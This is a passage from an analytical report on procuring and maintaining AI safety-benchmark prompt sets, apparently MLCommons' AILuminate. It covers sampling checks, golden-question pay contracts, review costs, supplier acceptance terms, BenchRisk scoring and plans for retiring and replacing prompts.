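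The volunteers made between 450 and 750 checks. If they had read 600 different prompts from the 24,000 in English, they would have had a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect that affected 1% of them. But the checks covered four languages and several suppliers. If 600 checks were divided evenly among three suppliers in four languages, each combination would get 50, and the chance of seeing a 1% defect in any one combination would be only about 40%.

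Duplicates are much harder to find by sampling. If the 24,000 prompts contained 1,000 duplicate pairs, a sample of 600 would include both members of only 0.6 pairs on average. One person also has to read both members to notice the duplication, and if 15 volunteers read 40 prompts each, that would happen for only 0.04 pairs on average.

A buyer needs separate tests for defects in single items and defects in the set. A reader can spot a prompt that is implausible or in the wrong category, but repetition and gaps in coverage show up only when software compares all the items. The contract could set a limit for each kind of defect, such as four defective prompts in a sample of 100 and 5% surplus duplicates in the whole file.

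MLCommons examined the whole prompt set for semantic diversity and hazard coverage, compared its prompt lengths with those in two public datasets, and used software to sort the prompts into 13 clusters by meaning. These analyses could reveal a missing subject, but they are less useful for detecting near-duplicates, which would appear as overlapping dots on a map of the prompts.

### Paying people by their results on check items

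Buyers can also test the people doing the work with check items, often called golden questions, which are tasks with known answers hidden among ordinary ones. Two 2025 papers with several authors in common study how to pay annotators when an employer can check only some of their work: *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues) and *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues).

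In both papers, the company offers a contract and the annotator then decides how carefully to work. The company sees only the results of n checks. The papers assume that each further improvement takes the annotator at least as much effort as the last and benefits the company no more than the last did. They also assume that annotators are risk-averse, so they would prefer a guaranteed $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

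A binary contract pays annotators a bonus if they pass the test, while a linear contract pays in proportion to their results. Suppose a careful annotator gets 92% of check items right on average, and the company tests them on 20. If it pays $80 for at least 18 correct answers, the annotator has a 21% chance of losing the whole bonus through bad luck. If it pays $4 for each correct answer, the annotator earns $73.60 on average, and usually within $5 of that.

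Both papers measure how far the company falls short of what it could achieve if it could observe effort directly. As the number of checks, n, grows, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with binary contracts and 1/n with linear ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. If these rates held exactly, going from 25 checks to 100 would cut the shortfall to 42% of its former size with a binary contract and to 25% with a linear one.

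The binary result is poorer than one might expect because annotators adjust their effort to the test. If their quality were fixed, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially as the number of checks grew. But as the test becomes more accurate, a careful annotator can ease off and still expect to pass, so their quality drifts down towards the pass mark. A supplier that knows the buyer tolerates four defects in 100 has the same reason to aim for just under four.

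These are mathematical results, and the simulations that support them share their assumptions. Liu, Cai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, but it compared two kinds of check item rather than contracts. The items were either ordinary questions with clear answers or instructions such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every check right did better on the rest of the work than those who missed one or more, and the gap was larger for the ordinary questions. The paper recommends check items that look like the rest of the work and whose answers are certain. The experiment supports using such items to identify careful annotators, but it does not show that a bonus makes anyone more careful.

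Many labelling tasks have no certain answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimated how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to inspect when the task is to choose the better of two model responses. For three of their four datasets, the estimate was 100 to 500, which is impractical if the annotator produces 1,000 a week. They propose showing annotators some items twice and checking whether they give the same answer. This needs no expert, but their model assumes that careless annotators answer at random, and someone who always picks the response on the left would pass the check.

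Neither method suits prompt writing. A writer's prompt about fraud can't be checked against a correct one, because none exists, and giving the writer the same brief twice would produce a near-duplicate. A bonus tied to the few things a check can measure would also draw effort away from originality, as the multitask model predicts.

Reviewing prompts is a form of labelling, so a buyer can test reviewers with check items, which are prompts whose correct label is already known. Suppose a buyer plants 20 defective prompts in a delivery and the reviewer catches 14 of them, or 70%. If the same reviewer finds 28 defects among the supplier's own prompts, the true number is probably about 40.

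### More prompts or more review

Money spent on review could have bought more prompts. Suppose a buyer has $24,000, a prompt costs $2 to write, and a two-minute review costs 40 cents. One prompt in ten is defective because it asks for something harmless, so no system ever fails on it. Reviewers remove 80% of the defective prompts and never remove a sound one. For a system that fails on 5% of sound prompts, the results are:

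| | No review | Every prompt reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in the final set | 12,000 | 9,200 |
| Share defective | 10% | 2.2% |
| Average measured violation rate | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| Typical error, whole set | 0.53 points | 0.25 points |
| Typical error, one of 12 categories | 0.82 points | 0.79 points |

The typical error combines the bias from defective prompts with random error, assuming items are independent. Review halves the error for the whole set, where bias accounts for most of it. Review barely changes the error for a single category, because the loss of prompts cancels most of the benefit.

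The buyer might also have several people read each prompt. If the aim is an average rating, for instance of realism, the number of readers per prompt that gives the most precise average for the money is

√((w / r) × (Vᵣ / Vₚ))

Here w is the cost of writing a prompt and r is the cost of one reading. Vᵣ is the variance between readers' ratings of the same prompt, and Vₚ is the variance between prompts. If writing a prompt costs $2 and each reading costs 40 cents, the formula gives about two readers per prompt when Vᵣ equals Vₚ, and about one when Vᵣ is a quarter of Vₚ. If prompts cost nothing to write, one reader per prompt is always enough.

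Studies of human ratings, which generally treat items as free, disagree on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. In *Forest vs Tree* (2025), Pandita, Korn and colleagues found that adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, and recommended more than ten ratings for each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile.

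The disagreement seems to depend largely on what the ratings are for. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its responses randomly altered. For ratings of how safe conversations were, some measures that use the full range of opinion could distinguish the models with 1,000 ratings, 100 for each of ten conversations. A measure based on the most common rating needed 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation. But for a set of social media comments, the same measure worked best with one rating per comment.

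Ten conversations are too few to cover 12 hazard categories. A buyer who mainly wants to remove defective prompts should probably have one person read each prompt and a second person read only the doubtful ones.

In the same study's social media data, the same people rated whole batches of comments. When the simulation accounted for this, the measure based on the most common rating required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. Similarly, 600 checks by 15 volunteers are less informative than 600 checks by 600 different people, because one unusually strict volunteer affects the verdict on about 40 prompts.

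### Rejection without pay

Paying the supplier only if the order passes an acceptance test puts the supplier at great risk. If an order is worth $48,000 and 3% of the supplier's prompts are defective, the plan that allows four defects in a sample of 100 gives the supplier an 18% chance of earning nothing. To break even on average, the supplier would have to raise its price from $4 an item to about $4.90, and a risk-averse supplier would want more. A small specialist group may not be able to bid.

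Writers who are paid only for accepted prompts have a reason to avoid unusual ideas. If reviewers reject 5% of ordinary prompts and 30% of unfamiliar ones, a writer paid $2 per accepted prompt earns an average of $1.90 for each ordinary prompt and $1.40 for each unfamiliar one, even if both take ten minutes to write. The buyer would lose examples like the Nigerian students' objection to a cat's eye, which a reviewer elsewhere could easily dismiss as a mistake. This prediction follows from the incentives and has no direct experimental support, but workers on Mechanical Turk told Mao and colleagues that they had stopped early for fear of rejection.

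Rejecting a delivery without paying for any of it also damages trust. A buyer who keeps the rejected file can use the good prompts for free, and the supplier cannot easily tell. If the buyer returns the file, the supplier has a strong incentive to sell it to someone else, possibly a developer that will train on it. The buyer can avoid both problems by paying for the good prompts in a rejected delivery and keeping the rights to them.

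Several other terms can reduce the risk without removing the incentive to do good work:

- **Deductions:** The buyer cuts the price by 2% for each defect in a sample of 100. The supplier with 3% defects then loses about 6% on average, instead of risking the whole payment.
- **Paid revision:** The buyer returns defective prompts and pays for the time spent fixing them. If 5% of 12,000 prompts need three minutes each at $12 an hour, this costs $360. Because paying for repairs could reward careless first drafts, the contract should cap the number of paid revisions.
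- **Staged payment:** The supplier delivers in batches and gets most of the money as each one passes, so one failed batch does not cost it the whole order. The buyer holds back perhaps 20% until software has checked the complete set, since duplicates can be in different batches.
- **Paid pilot:** Both sides judge the same 100 prompts before the main order and discuss every disagreement. This is the cheapest time to discover that they have different ideas of what counts as realistic.

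With any of these terms, a third person should decide disputed cases, because a buyer who judges its own deductions gains by finding defects.

### Replacing prompts after the purchase

A test set that passes inspection still becomes less useful as models improve and prompts leak. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to score how well benchmarks guard against this. Their system, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is the product of the two, and a benchmark earns points for reducing it. For example, unlimited testing by developers has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts how often developers can run the test, which reviewers estimate cuts the likelihood to 0.3. The risk therefore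 falls from 0.8 to 0.24, and the benchmark earns 0.56 points.

One of the five BenchRisk scores is for longevity. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100, the private version of the reasoning test ARC-AGI scored 52, and none of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28. The median was 5.5, which MLCommons reports as 5. Most of the low-scoring benchmarks make all their questions public so that other researchers can repeat the work.

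MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but six of BenchRisk's eleven authors also worked on AILuminate, and the list of failures began with problems that MLCommons had found in its own benchmarks. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this probably favours the benchmarks they scored early. BenchRisk's longevity score also counts protective practices rather than measuring how long a benchmark lasts. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with models' progress on seven benchmarks, but consider seven too few to support a conclusion. Keeping a test set secret may not be enough to make it last. ARC-AGI's designers suspect that some 10,000 evaluations over four years allowed competitors to overfit to the private version.

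In April 2026, MLCommons announced a Continuous Prompt Stewardship System to keep replacing AILuminate's prompts. MLCommons would decide when to retire a prompt using measurements that draw on the item response model. It would retire a prompt, for instance, if the prompt no longer separates good systems from bad ones, if nearly every system passes it, or if its results have started to track those of other prompts. After each change, MLCommons would recalculate the balance of hazards, difficulty and language, and add any gaps to the specification for the next prompts.

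The plan would also change who writes the prompts. MLCommons wants to replace contracted suppliers with its own staff, volunteers from its member organizations, members of the public whose identity it has confirmed, and hired specialists, all of whom would have to qualify first. Volunteers would have no per-prompt pay to maximize, but some of MLCommons' members develop the systems it tests. The announcement mentions no rule to keep a developer's employees from writing prompts for a test of their employer's systems.

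The planned record of each prompt's origin should help prevent another conflict like the one over whether people wrote all the v1.0 prompts. McGregor and colleagues support Toloka's account, since they list AILuminate among the benchmarks that intentionally used language models to produce their data.

Much of this was still a plan in April. MLCommons already had a private official set, reserve prompts and working relationships with the companies whose models it tests. It said it was building the first parts of the new system during 2026 and promised a paper with the full technical details. That paper does not seem to have appeared yet.

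Other benchmarks have chosen simpler rules. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a programming test, committed to adding at least 40 new private problems every six months, starting on 1 November 2026. *GIM* (2026), which tests several cognitive skills together, has no fixed schedule. Its maintainers would remove a public item and recalibrate the test on the remaining ones if there were credible evidence that a model had memorized it.

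MLCommons' approach is more flexible than retiring prompts on a fixed schedule, but individual safety prompts are hard to measure because failures are rare. If ten systems each fail on a prompt 2% of the time, there is an 82% chance that all ten will pass it in a single round. A rule that retired every prompt that all the systems passed would discard most of a good set and keep the harder prompts, so violation rates would rise even if no system had changed. Systems may also all pass a prompt because it has leaked or because they have become safer. New prompts on the same subject, at the same intended difficulty, would help to distinguish these explanations.

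Upkeep turns a buyer's single purchase into a continuing relationship. Replacing a fifth of a 12,000-prompt set each year would take 2,400 new prompts. At $4 an item, with $2 going to the writer, the supplier would earn at most $4,800 a year, or $24,000 over five years. In the earlier example, a supplier could save $15,360 by filling its first order with variations. The risk of losing future work would outweigh that saving only if the buyer had at least a 64% chance of catching the supplier and then ended the contract.
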